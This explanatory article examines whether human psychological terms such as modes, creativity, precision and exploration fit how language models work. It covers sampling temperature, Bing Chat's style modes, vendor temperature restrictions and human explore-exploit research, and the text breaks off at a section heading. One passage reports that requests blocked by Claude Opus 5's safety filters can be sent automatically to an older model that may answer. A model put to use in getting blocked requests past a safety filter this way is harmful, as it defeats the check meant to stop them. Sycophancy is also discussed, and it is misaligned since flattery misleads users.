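# Anthropomorphism in descriptions of language model cognition

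## What it means to describe a language model in human terms

People often describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in terms taken from human psychology. A typical example is "The model shifts between exploratory and precise modes, as people do." This sentence contains two claims, and some speakers intend a third, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

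The claim about behaviour is the easiest to check. Anyone can send a model the same request a hundred times under each of several conditions and compare how much the answers vary. The claim about mechanism is harder to check. "Modes" suggests that something inside the model changes state, and "as people do" suggests that the change resembles what happens in a person who stops brainstorming and starts proofreading. Confirming that would require an understanding of both processes, which the answers alone can't provide. Some speakers also mean that the exploratory mode feels like something to the model, which is a claim about experience that counting answers can't settle.

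Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between observable performance and the capacities behind it, and want researchers to assess each capacity separately. Their review also reports that people attribute minds along the two dimensions of agency, which covers planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure and consciousness. A system may appear strong on agency without giving any grounds for attributing experience.

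### How a model produces text

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given any stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example "The first person to walk on the Moon was", for which "Neil Armstrong" is a good continuation. Someone who types in those words is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast body of text that people have made public.

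The computation runs roughly as follows. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that arise along the way are the activations, and they differ with every text. The numbers that govern the arithmetic are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. At the end every candidate token *i* has a score *s*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

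*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

With only three candidates, scored 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. A separate step then picks one token. It can always take the most probable or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature makes that draw more or less random. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a simple chatbot as two loops around this core. The inner loop repeats the draw until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's input and the program's replies.

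The weights come from training on text that people wrote. Each time the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that came next, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p* and adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as on an exam paper.

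Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses and by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) identifies a common error of picturing a neutral core with a removable layer of good manners on top. The finished product usually also includes hidden instructions, stored notes about the user, and tools such as search, whose results the software feeds back to the model before it generates more text.

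Two things follow for the sentence about modes. A change from varied to uniform answers can come from the random draw, from the wording of the request or from a different round of training, and a reader of the answers may be unable to tell which. And human-like output is exactly what both stages of training reward, so it is weak evidence by itself that a human-like process produced it. (Weak, not worthless: a network may well find some of the same solutions that people have found.)

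### Four views of mental vocabulary

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits or mental processes to something that is not human, with or without good grounds. Many writers, however, use the word as if it implied a mistake. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is judging a system only by human standards and so missing abilities that work differently.

Language prompts people to anthropomorphize more strongly than most other cues do. *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of history, nearly everything that produced open-ended and responsive language was a person. Assuming a mind behind fluent words is therefore a sensible habit, and chatbots trigger it whether or not they have minds.

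Computer scientists worried about describing programs in human terms long before there were capable chatbots. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to colleagues who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he needs to prove, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could persuade anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. He called the original kind of label a "wishful mnemonic". According to the blog note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for one of the fallacies in her essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

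Others in the field were less critical. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, Simon granted that artificial intelligence had "borrowed freely from the vocabulary of psychology" from the start. He added that his colleagues probably used words like "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists, who were still suspicious of such terms because of behaviourism. McDermott's test also fits today's models imperfectly, because he was writing about programs in which people wrote every line and chose every name. Nobody wrote an "understanding" loop in a language model, and most of the mental words come from people describing what it did. The test applies best when a company uses such a word to name a product feature.

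The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of using mental words for machines. *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post by Jessica on a statistical modelling blog, sets out his three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance means predicting from what the system is made of, and the design stance means predicting from what its makers built it to do. The intentional stance means treating the system as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would then do. Anybody who plays chess against a computer takes the intentional stance. A player who thinks "it wants my queen" can predict the next move far faster than by studying the circuit diagram, without committing to any claim about what goes on inside the computer.

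John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, similarly argued in 1983 that anthropomorphism is a good idea when it conveys something that other words cannot convey as conveniently. Jessica agrees that there is no clean line between systems that truly have beliefs and systems that are merely useful to treat as if they do, since nobody observes a person's beliefs directly either. She objects on practical grounds. McCarthy's defence, as she reads it, mostly suits someone debugging a program, who runs little risk of taking it for a person, but assuming that a chatbot understands may harm a suicidal user who talks to it. People are also bad at noticing when they have gone from describing a program as if it had beliefs to thinking that it does.

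One way to keep the benefit of human terms without attributing too much to a model is to ascribe as few mental states as possible. Jessica reports the philosopher Keith Frankish's proposal that a chatbot's behaviour can be explained by a single desire, to play the game of human-like chat, because that is what its makers trained it to do. One retired model "requested" a blog of its own. On Frankish's account, explaining this doesn't require a separate desire for a blog, because a program trained for role-play will produce such sentences.

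Shanahan thinks the intentional stance is harmless as long as people know they are using it. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody takes this literally. With language models, he thinks people take the shorthand too far, and he illustrates this with an invented case about what it means to know something. Alice asks her partner Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Bob understood that a person was asking, had an idea of what she already knew, and meant to inform her. He could also have looked at a map if in doubt. None of this is true of BOT. Shanahan allows that the bare model inside BOT might "know" which words tend to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he considers it a category mistake to equate this with knowing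 a fact about Africa. He compares it to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", which can't be the same as knowing a fact because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one.

Shanahan writes that the internal mechanisms of a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, but the rest of his argument does not support a claim that strong. If people mostly write true things about geography, then keeping track of what is true would be one good way to predict what they write next. Researchers would have to measure whether a given network does this.

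In a 2024 note, Shanahan rejected a common reading of his paper "Talking About Large Language Models", that language models are "just" next-token predictors and can never have beliefs. He had meant that it is not always appropriate to speak of belief when a model outputs a sentence, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word's ordinary use is in situations where somebody finds something out and acts differently afterwards. For example, a person can find out whether a pot is full of water by walking over and looking, but a simple chatbot cannot. A system that takes in images, fetches web pages or runs code is a little closer to being able to, and a robot that can go to the pot is closer still. With each step, there is less need for caution in speaking of belief.

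By this standard, the case for caution is weaker now than it was in 2022. Lin describes current products in which the software treats a model's output as a search or database query, runs it and returns the result to the model as new input. When a system looks something up and then corrects its earlier answer, that is rather like checking the pot, though the system still hasn't done all that Bob can do.

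The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie want writers to avoid human terms much more strictly. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they argue that mental verbs oversell the systems, encourage misplaced trust and hide the people responsible. In their view, writing that a chatbot "told" someone something implies that it intended to communicate, and writing that it "helps" students presents the program as being in charge. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026), they recommend "image labeling" instead of "image recognition", "output" instead of "answer", "success condition" instead of "goal" and "undesirable output" instead of "hallucination", the usual term for a confident falsehood. They also suggest, partly for the acronym, replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator".

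Some of these replacements lose no information. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as "ChatGPT assisted the students" and clearer about who did what. Other replacements are too vague. "Undesirable outputs" covers insults, refusals and invented court cases, and a lawyer would want to know which to expect. Bender and Inie anticipate this objection and answer that the system produces good and bad outputs in the same way and that only people can tell them apart. That is a fair warning against treating "hallucination" as the name of a special mechanism, but we still need a word for the falsehoods.

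Sean Goedecke argues for keeping human words in his blog post *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, a reply to Halvar Flake, who had made a proposal much like Bender and Inie's. Goedecke accepts that a base model predicts word sequences. But most people use assistants, and he describes the training of an assistant as narrowing the model from every kind of text that humans write to the kind that one particular personality might write, so personality words fit. His example compares two OpenAI models, 4o and o3. "4o is more obsequious" describes a real difference between them, and the careful version, that 4o more often produces text that a human would read as obsequious, is longer but adds little. Viewers likewise call a television character unpleasant without first explaining that a scriptwriter invented him.

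Goedecke also argues on moral grounds that people have often denied the inner lives of beings that had them, especially animals. He would rather err towards empathy, although he doubts that language models have an inner life. This is a reason to treat a system gently, but it isn't evidence about how the system works, and a reader can accept his point about "obsequious" without it. The word is useful as a prediction anyone can test, without any claim about a wish to please: if a user confidently states a wrong opinion, 4o should agree more often than o3.

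### How common the vocabulary is

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted human-like descriptions in research abstracts. They adapted a measure from *AnthroScore* (2024), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, that needs no word list. A program blanks out the name of the system in a sentence, so that "the model struggles with long inputs" becomes "___ struggles with long inputs". RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in blanks, then estimates how probable "he" or "she" is in the gap compared with "it". The score is the logarithm of that ratio. If "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.30 and "it" had 0.10, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. Ibrahim and Cheng marked an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

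Among 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model, the share describing it in human terms rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For papers about large language models, the share rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts from the main archive of language-technology research, it rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. Papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates, and papers on syntax and semantics had some of the lowest.

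The rise within each collection is more reliable than the levels. The older series ends at 11 per cent and the newer one starts at 34 per cent only a month later, so the level must depend heavily on which papers are counted. One sentence is enough to mark an abstract, so longer abstracts are more likely to be marked. The score measures where a human pronoun would fit, which may reflect only the field's writing habits, since an author who writes that a model "struggles" may believe nothing unusual about it.

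Ibrahim and Cheng are concerned more with the assumptions behind human terms than with the terms themselves. They list five assumptions, one for each stage of work on a model, and grant that each has been useful.

| Stage | Assumption | Where it helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods suit models best | Having models write out steps before an answer | Running the intermediate steps on internal numbers instead of words |
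| Alignment (making behaviour safe and helpful) | Models should reason about human values | Training on human preferences | Detailed specifications for each role; methods from control engineering |
| Evaluation | Human-style tests measure models well | Standardised exams as benchmarks | Tests designed around the models' own weak points |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like output calls for human judgements about intention | Naming problems such as sycophancy | Treating the output as simulation |
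| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Structured input forms |

The row on explaining behaviour shows how a word like Goedecke's "obsequious" can describe a model's behaviour well but suggest the wrong fix. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". Ibrahim and Cheng warn that this name may lead engineers to try remedies suited to a servile person, such as instructions to be more independent, when the cause may be what human raters rewarded.

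News writers use mental verbs for AI less often than one might guess. Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs attached to "AI" and "ChatGPT". According to SciTechDaily's article on their study, *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026), the most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 cases, and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32. Many of the 661 were not anthropomorphic. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" means that people should train it. Only sentences such as "AI needs to understand the real world" come near to treating the system as a person, and the researchers conclude that anthropomorphism comes in degrees.

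This seems to conflict with *AnthroScore*, which found much more anthropomorphism in news headlines than in research abstracts. But the two studies measured different things. *AnthroScore* used a pronoun test, which picks up any human-sounding verb, and headlines are short and written to attract attention. Aune and her colleagues looked for mental verbs next to two particular names across whole articles. Their raw counts would also be more informative alongside the total number of times "AI" appears in the collection. Their study does establish that a list of suspicious verbs is a poor way to detect anthropomorphism, since the same verb may be anthropomorphic in some sentences but not others.

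### Four questions for any comparison

If the verb alone cannot settle whether a description is sound, one has to look at what the description claims. Four questions take a comparison between a model and a person apart:

1. **What behaviour did someone observe?** The answer should name the model, the input and the settings, and say what came out and how often. "It became more creative" is not yet an observation.
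2. **What do researchers know about the human process?** "As people do" is only as good as the psychology behind it, and people's own accounts of their minds are a doubtful source for that.
3. **What do researchers know about the model's process?** The evidence may come from the code that picks the tokens, from the activations or from experiments that change one thing at a time. The model's own text about itself needs separate checking.
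4. **Does the comparison predict anything new?** A useful comparison leads someone to expect a result that they would not have expected from the observed behaviour alone, and the result could turn out otherwise. If "exploratory mode" only renames the fact that the answers varied, then McDermott's G0034 would have done as well.

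## "Creative" and "precise" settings: what they change

Some chatbots have had a control with labels such as "Creative" and "Precise", so descriptions of a model shifting between exploratory and precise modes sometimes refer to a literal button. Depending on the product, the button may change how randomly the model picks words, switch to another model, add an instruction, or make the model write more before it answers. Some of these changes resemble a person deciding to be careful much more than others do.

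### What temperature does

The setting that people most often link to creativity is the sampling temperature, *T*. Once the model has scored the candidate tokens, the software divides each score *z*ᵢ by *T* before it turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 0.5, dividing by *T* turns the scores into 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the first candidate has a probability of 54.6/63.0, or 0.87. The same steps give the other entries, rounded to two places:

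| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The first candidate is about 55 times as likely as the third at *T* = 0.5, but less than 3 times as likely at *T* = 2. The ranking stays the same because every score is divided by the same positive number. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software always takes the top candidate instead, which engineers call greedy sampling. Even then, the reply may vary between runs. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

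Temperature can affect the model's own computation for every token after the first, because the scores for those tokens depend on the tokens already drawn. The model computes the first token's scores before temperature acts. If a story begins "The old" and the next token drawn is "lighthouse" rather than "man", the activations from then on are those for a story about a lighthouse. Such differences add up quickly. If every step of a ten-token reply offered the three candidates in the table, the chance of drawing the top one all ten times would be 24 per cent at *T* = 0.5, 1.7 per cent at *T* = 1 and 0.1 per cent at *T* = 2.

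The same numbers show why "precise" is a doubtful name for a low temperature. Imagine that the candidates are three years, offered in answer to a history question, and that the top-scoring year is wrong and the second one right. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the wrong year from 67 to 87 per cent and halves the chance of the right one. The answers become more consistent and less accurate. (Scientists do call an instrument precise when its readings agree with one another, right or wrong, but few people who click on "Precise" have that sense in mind.)

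### A test of the "creativity parameter"

Many writers have described high temperature as making a model more creative. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 assistant model with downloadable weights. They used one prompt, "Write a story.", and changed only the temperature. Their baseline, which they called the exemplar, was the story produced by greedy decoding.

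They generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2 and measured how far each story was from the exemplar in wording and in meaning. The wording already varied a good deal at temperatures below 1. High-temperature stories were not much further from the exemplar in meaning than low-temperature ones, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Small batches of stories were more spread out at high temperatures, so someone who generates only a few would come across something different sooner.

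Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. The software in the experiment drew only from the 50 top-scoring tokens at each step. Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so the same 50 tokens are available after any given text at every temperature above zero. Any story that can appear at a temperature of 2 can therefore also appear at 0.334, given enough attempts.

Distance from a baseline is a crude stand-in for creativity, so the researchers also asked 36 people, most of them with little experience of writing or reviewing stories, to rate five stories each. There were 31 stories in all. The raters knew that a language model had written them but not that the temperature differed, and they used five-point scales for four qualities:

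- **Novelty:** how much the story differs from the exemplar.
- **Typicality:** how far it has the same form as the exemplar.
- **Cohesion:** whether the sentences, characters and events fit together.
- **Coherence:** how easy the story is to understand and follow.

Novelty rose by about 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or roughly 0.6 points over the full range. The stories also became less coherent, by 0.24 points per unit. Typicality and cohesion showed no reliable change. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate, even though the slope for novelty is steeper. Their labels reflect how much of the variation in ratings their statistical model explained, including variation between raters. The effects on novelty and coherence are both small, and the effect on coherence only narrowly passes the usual test of significance.

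The ratings were also noisy. Agreement was lowest on novelty, and some raters counted a switch to fantasy as novel in itself. The experiment used one old model, one prompt and 31 simple stories, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The paper notes that if creativity required only randomness, pure noise would be the most interesting thing anyone could make. Despite its limits, the experiment makes it hard to defend simply equating temperature with creativity.

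### Bing Chat's three modes

The best-known "Creative" and "Precise" buttons, those in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, did not simply set the temperature. The chatbot launched in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) described it as running on a variety of technologies from Microsoft and OpenAI, including OpenAI's GPT-4. On 24 February, Mike Davidson of Microsoft announced that his team had been "tweaking dials" and that some users could now choose a more precise, balanced or creative style (quoted in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft rolls out Bing's new tone controls today*, 2023). The selector was live by 1 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023).

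Users saw one assistant with three conversational styles. The on-screen labels, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023), described responses as "original and imaginative" in Creative mode and "factual and concise" in Precise mode. The headline of Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* presented the choice as one of tone for the chatbot's "personality".

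Mikhail Parakhin, who headed web services at Microsoft, described what the selector changed in a public reply on 1 March, quoted by OnMSFT (2023): "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." Some users had guessed that it changed only the temperature. Fine-tuning and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) are forms of the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A user who switched from Creative to Precise could therefore be sending the next question to a different set of weights, with different hidden instructions.

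Parakhin's reply doesn't specify how much each change contributed, and "etc." may well include temperature. But a later upgrade fits his account. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft: Bing Chat Precise Mode Now Better* (2023) reported that Microsoft upgraded Precise mode separately in September 2023. Parakhin joked that some users had noticed the change only as a decline in Creative, since "now even Precise is better".

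A small trial by a Gizmodo reporter suggests that the labels predicted behaviour only partly. When the reporter asked for an opinion on bears, Precise mode produced a disclaimer about having opinions and a few facts. Balanced mode's answer described bears as fascinating and gave some facts. Creative mode's answer opened the same way but included many more facts and some material on the Chicago Bears football team. These differences are what one would expect of a person in a factual or a playful mood. But when the reporter asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Precise mode produced a short one, while Creative mode produced only an outline.

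Anyone reasoning from human moods would have predicted the opposite. One attempt per mode proves little, since a second attempt might have gone differently. Still, a mismatch between a mode's label and its behavior is unsurprising if each mode has its own training and hidden instructions, because either could affect how it handles requests for essays.

### Whether users can still set the temperature

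Developers often can't change the temperature on the leading companies' newest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of a custom temperature as a consideration for developers moving to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had already restricted the setting on earlier models. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, records that a developer who requested 0.2 from a GPT-5 model received an error message allowing only the default value of 1. According to Braintrust, a company that sells tools for building AI products, developers using GPT-5.1 and later models could set a temperature only if they turned reasoning off, an option GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer.

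Anthropic's newer models also stopped accepting custom temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, still accepted them, according to Anthropic's instructions for that model. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, reject any value except the default, and Anthropic recommends guiding them through the prompt instead.

Google first discouraged developers from changing the temperature setting and then disabled it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* acknowledges that earlier models often benefited from tuning temperature to control "creativity versus determinism", but strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0, the value for which Google optimised the model's reasoning. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores any temperature a developer sets, and it plans for future generations to return an error if one is set. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* asks developers to delete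 the setting from their code and describes a choice of low, medium or high "thinking level" instead.

Google advises against lowering Gemini 3's temperature below 1.0 because doing so may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks, where most people would want precision. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that models like Gemini 3 write a hidden draft before the answer and that a low temperature can leave the draft stuck. A plausible mechanism is that once a passage has repeated itself, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation, and a low temperature removes the randomness that would have broken the loop.

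One participant in the forum thread objected that being a "reasoning" model was no valid reason for GPT-5 to lack a temperature setting. EmpirioLabs, which offers access to Google's smaller model Gemma 4, still lets developers choose a temperature from 0 to 2 and, separately, a level of reasoning effort. UT Dallas' help page *How to Tune Conversation Parameters* still presents temperature and response length as ways to make output "more creative or precise".

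### Four things called a "mode"

A report that a chatbot "went into precise mode" can therefore refer to at least four different changes:

| What "mode" refers to | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sampling setting | The odds in the draw for each token | Temperature in the Llama 2-Chat experiment |
| A different model | The weights | Part of the difference between Bing Chat's modes |
| An instruction in the prompt | The text that the model processes | "Provide concise, focused responses" |
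| A trained switch for longer reasoning | How much text the model produces before its answer | Thinking level in Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Products can combine these, as Bing Chat did, and users can't always tell them apart. A June 2026 entry in OpenAI's changelog mentions an "Instant model" used in ChatGPT, so a setting that appears to control speed may also change the model.

When people say that a model becomes careful "as people do", they have in mind an everyday description of a careful person, not a theory of what happens in her head. She has a reason to be careful, such as a contract that she must not get wrong. She keeps that reason in mind while she works, slows down, checks the parts that matter and leaves out what she can't support.

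Lowering the temperature has little in common with being careful. Both produce fewer surprising words, but a careful person avoids words because they may be wrong, while a low temperature makes words less likely because the model scored them lower. The temperature value isn't in the text the model processes, so it can affect the model's computation only through the words already sampled. A closer human comparison is the noise in people's choices, which psychologists study in experiments on exploration.

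**Switching models** can change how careful the answers are, but only because a different model is writing them. This still happens in current products. According to Anthropic, when the safety filters on Claude Opus 5 block a request about cybersecurity, developers can have the software send it automatically to the older Opus 4.8. If the older model answers, a user might think that one assistant had hesitated and then changed its mind.

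**A reasoning switch** makes a model resemble a person who slows down and, at least by the vendors' accounts, checks their work. Google writes that on difficult tasks Gemini 3.8 Flash takes smaller reasoning steps, uses tools repeatedly and verifies its work along the way. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 at maximum effort can be prone to "overthinking" simple tasks, much as a person might fuss over an easy job. Both companies are describing their own products and give no measurements. But lowering the effort on Opus 5 reduces the intermediate text without reliably shortening the answer, whereas a person in a hurry would probably cut both. Whether a longer draft is more careful depends on what the extra text contributes to the answer.

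**An instruction to be precise** resembles a requirement that a person keeps in mind. The instruction is in the text from the start, so it can affect the activations behind even the first token, and it normally stays there while the model writes the rest of the reply.

An instruction can therefore do something that temperature can't. If the wrong year scores highest of the three, no temperature will put the right year first. An instruction such as "Give a year only if the evidence is clear, and otherwise give the decade" changes the text from which the model computes its scores, so "the 1840s" might overtake all three years, though whether it does in a given model has to be measured. Peeperkorn and colleagues draw a similar contrast. They suggest that changing the prompt reaches different "slices" of what a model has learned, and they expected temperature to do the same if it really was the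 creativity parameter. However, they varied only the temperature, so their experiment doesn't show how much a prompt would have changed the stories.

Two limits on length in Anthropic's products illustrate the same difference. The max_tokens setting cuts off the output at a fixed number of tokens, and the software doesn't pass this number to the model, so the model can't plan for it. A task budget gives the model a running countdown, which Anthropic says the model uses to prioritise work and finish in good order. Temperature, like max_tokens, is hidden from the model, whereas the model can read an instruction and use it as it uses the countdown.

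Vendors now also recommend instructions for what people once used temperature to do. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the text that the developer places before the user's. For a related model, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the thinking level and a fixed output template. An instruction can also substitute for the reasoning switch. When developers need to keep Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort for speed, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence telling it to think carefully through the problem before responding.

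The comparison with a careful person is also limited because someone else wrote the instruction. The nearest human case is an employee whose manager has asked for care. That employee would probably take a request to check the first date in a list to cover the others too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 reads instructions more literally than its predecessor and "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at lower effort. For Opus 5, the company advises developers to remove old double-checking instructions, because the model already verifies its work and the reminder makes it check too much.

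A model may also respond to "be precise" by writing text that only sounds precise. Its training data contain plenty of careful writing, and it can easily imitate the hedges and decimal places without getting more facts right. To test this, one could ask a model the same hundred history questions with and without an instruction to take special care over dates, at the same temperature and level of effort. A person given that instruction should make fewer mistakes about dates and write about everything else much as before. If the model does the same, then comparing it to a person has let us predict something we could not have predicted from "the answers vary less". If the dates are wrong as often as before but now include the day and month, the instruction has changed only the style.

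## Exploration in people and in language models

Calling a chatbot "exploratory" borrows a word that psychologists use for a particular kind of choice. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of a couple on a dinner date who can go back to their favourite restaurant (exploitation) or try one they know nothing about (exploration). The better choice depends partly on how long they will be in town, because if they discover a good restaurant on their last night, they can't return to it.

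### Directed and random exploration in people

Psychologists usually replace the restaurants with slot machines. Suppose the left machine has paid an average of 50 points over three plays, and the right machine paid 47 on its only play. The left machine is the better bet if one play remains, but the right machine is worth trying if six remain. One result is weak evidence of its average, and a player who finds that it pays more can use it for the other five plays.

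Robert Wilson and colleagues turned this into an experiment, the Horizon Task, in 2014. The experimenter dictates the first four plays to control how much the player knows about each machine. The player then has either one or six free choices. The analysis covers only the first free choice, when the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain.

In some games, the player has seen three results from one machine and one from the other. The less familiar machine offers more information, and players who choose it more often when they have six choices left are showing directed exploration. In other games, the player has seen two results from each machine, so neither offers more information and the sensible choice is the machine with the higher average. Players who choose the machine with the lower average more often when they have six choices left are showing random exploration, because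 their choices have become noisier. Wang and Wilson found both effects in 65 people, which matches the results of earlier studies.

The two kinds of exploration appear to be separate. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to stimulate a region at the front of the brain. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that only directed exploration correlates with how heavily people discount future rewards. Noise in decisions can still be useful, because nobody can compute the best sequence of choices in most problems of this kind, and choosing with the right amount of noise can come close to it.

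### A possible mode switch in the brain

These findings don't show that people switch between modes, because their choices could become gradually more exploratory as the number of remaining plays grows. The best candidate for a real switch is in the locus coeruleus, a pair of tiny cell clusters in the brainstem. These cells are the brain's main source of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in alertness. Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2005 that they fire in two modes.

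In the phasic mode, the cells fire in short bursts at moments that matter for the task. *Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson's disease* explains that these bursts are thought to strengthen whatever is already dominant in the brain's processing and suppress weaker competitors. In the tonic mode, the cells fire at a persistently high rate and strengthen everything equally, which encourages a person to leave the task and explore. If the theory is right, "mode" here means the firing pattern of one small structure, and focus, distractibility and choice change with that pattern.

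The theory remains influential. *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*, a review from August 2026, still treats these firing patterns as the core neural mechanism behind the balance between exploring and exploiting. But *From pupil to the brain* notes that nobody knows what triggers a shift from one mode to the other. It also describes a rival "network reset" theory, in which noradrenaline helps brain networks reorganise quickly when circumstances change. According to *New approaches for the quantification and targeting of noradrenergic dysfunction*, recent work suggests that the locus coeruleus has sub-domains with their own connections. A single mode for the whole brain is less plausible if these sub-domains can act separately.

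Testing the theory in people is also difficult. Researchers often measure pupil size as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* measured it in 35 people playing a version of the Horizon Task, and concluded that the pupil's response "selectively reflects value of control". This is a narrower claim than that a wide pupil means someone is exploring. Researchers can also use drugs that raise noradrenaline, but the Parkinson's paper suggests that one of them, atomoxetine, may push some people towards the phasic mode and others towards the tonic one, depending on the state of their locus coeruleus. So even for people, a real switch between modes is a serious hypothesis rather than an established fact.

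### The "temperature" of a person's choices

Psychologists do use the word "temperature" for people, which makes the comparison with a chatbot's settings tempting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use a standard formula for the probability of choosing machine *k*:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*βV*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*βV*ⱼ), where *V*ₖ = *Q*ₖ + *φS*ₖ + *ρR*ₖ

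*Q*ₖ is the player's estimate of machine *k*'s average payout, and *S*ₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate. *R*ₖ is 1 if the player chose that machine last time and 0 otherwise. *φ* is the bonus for uncertainty, which measures directed exploration, and *ρ* measures the habit of repeating a choice. *β* is one divided by the temperature, so a low *β* means noisy choices.

This formula has the same form as the one that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. An engineer sets the temperature to produce choices, whereas a psychologist calculates which value of *β* best fits the choices a player has already made. The fitted value also reflects every influence on the player that the formula leaves out. In Wang and Wilson's example, a diner avoids a restaurant after seeing an ex-partner walk in, and a scientist who doesn't know about the ex would count this as noise.

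To find out how much of the noise has such causes, Wang and Wilson showed players every game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. A player who picks the lower-average machine 30 per cent of the time purely at random should choose differently in the two showings 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), while one whose choices depend entirely on what the machines have paid should never choose differently. Real players fell in between, and Wang and Wilson estimate that the results on screen account for at least 14 per cent of the apparent noise. The rest may be truly random or have causes unrelated to the game.

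Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to a simple program that contains no *β*. The program picks the machine that looks best, except on a fixed share of rounds, when it picks at random. As that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the fitted *β* fell from 0.111 to 0.012. The fitted value described the randomness of the program's choices well, although nothing inside the program corresponded to it. A person's fitted temperature likewise describes their choices and doesn't show that there is a corresponding setting in their head.

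### Language models at the slot machines

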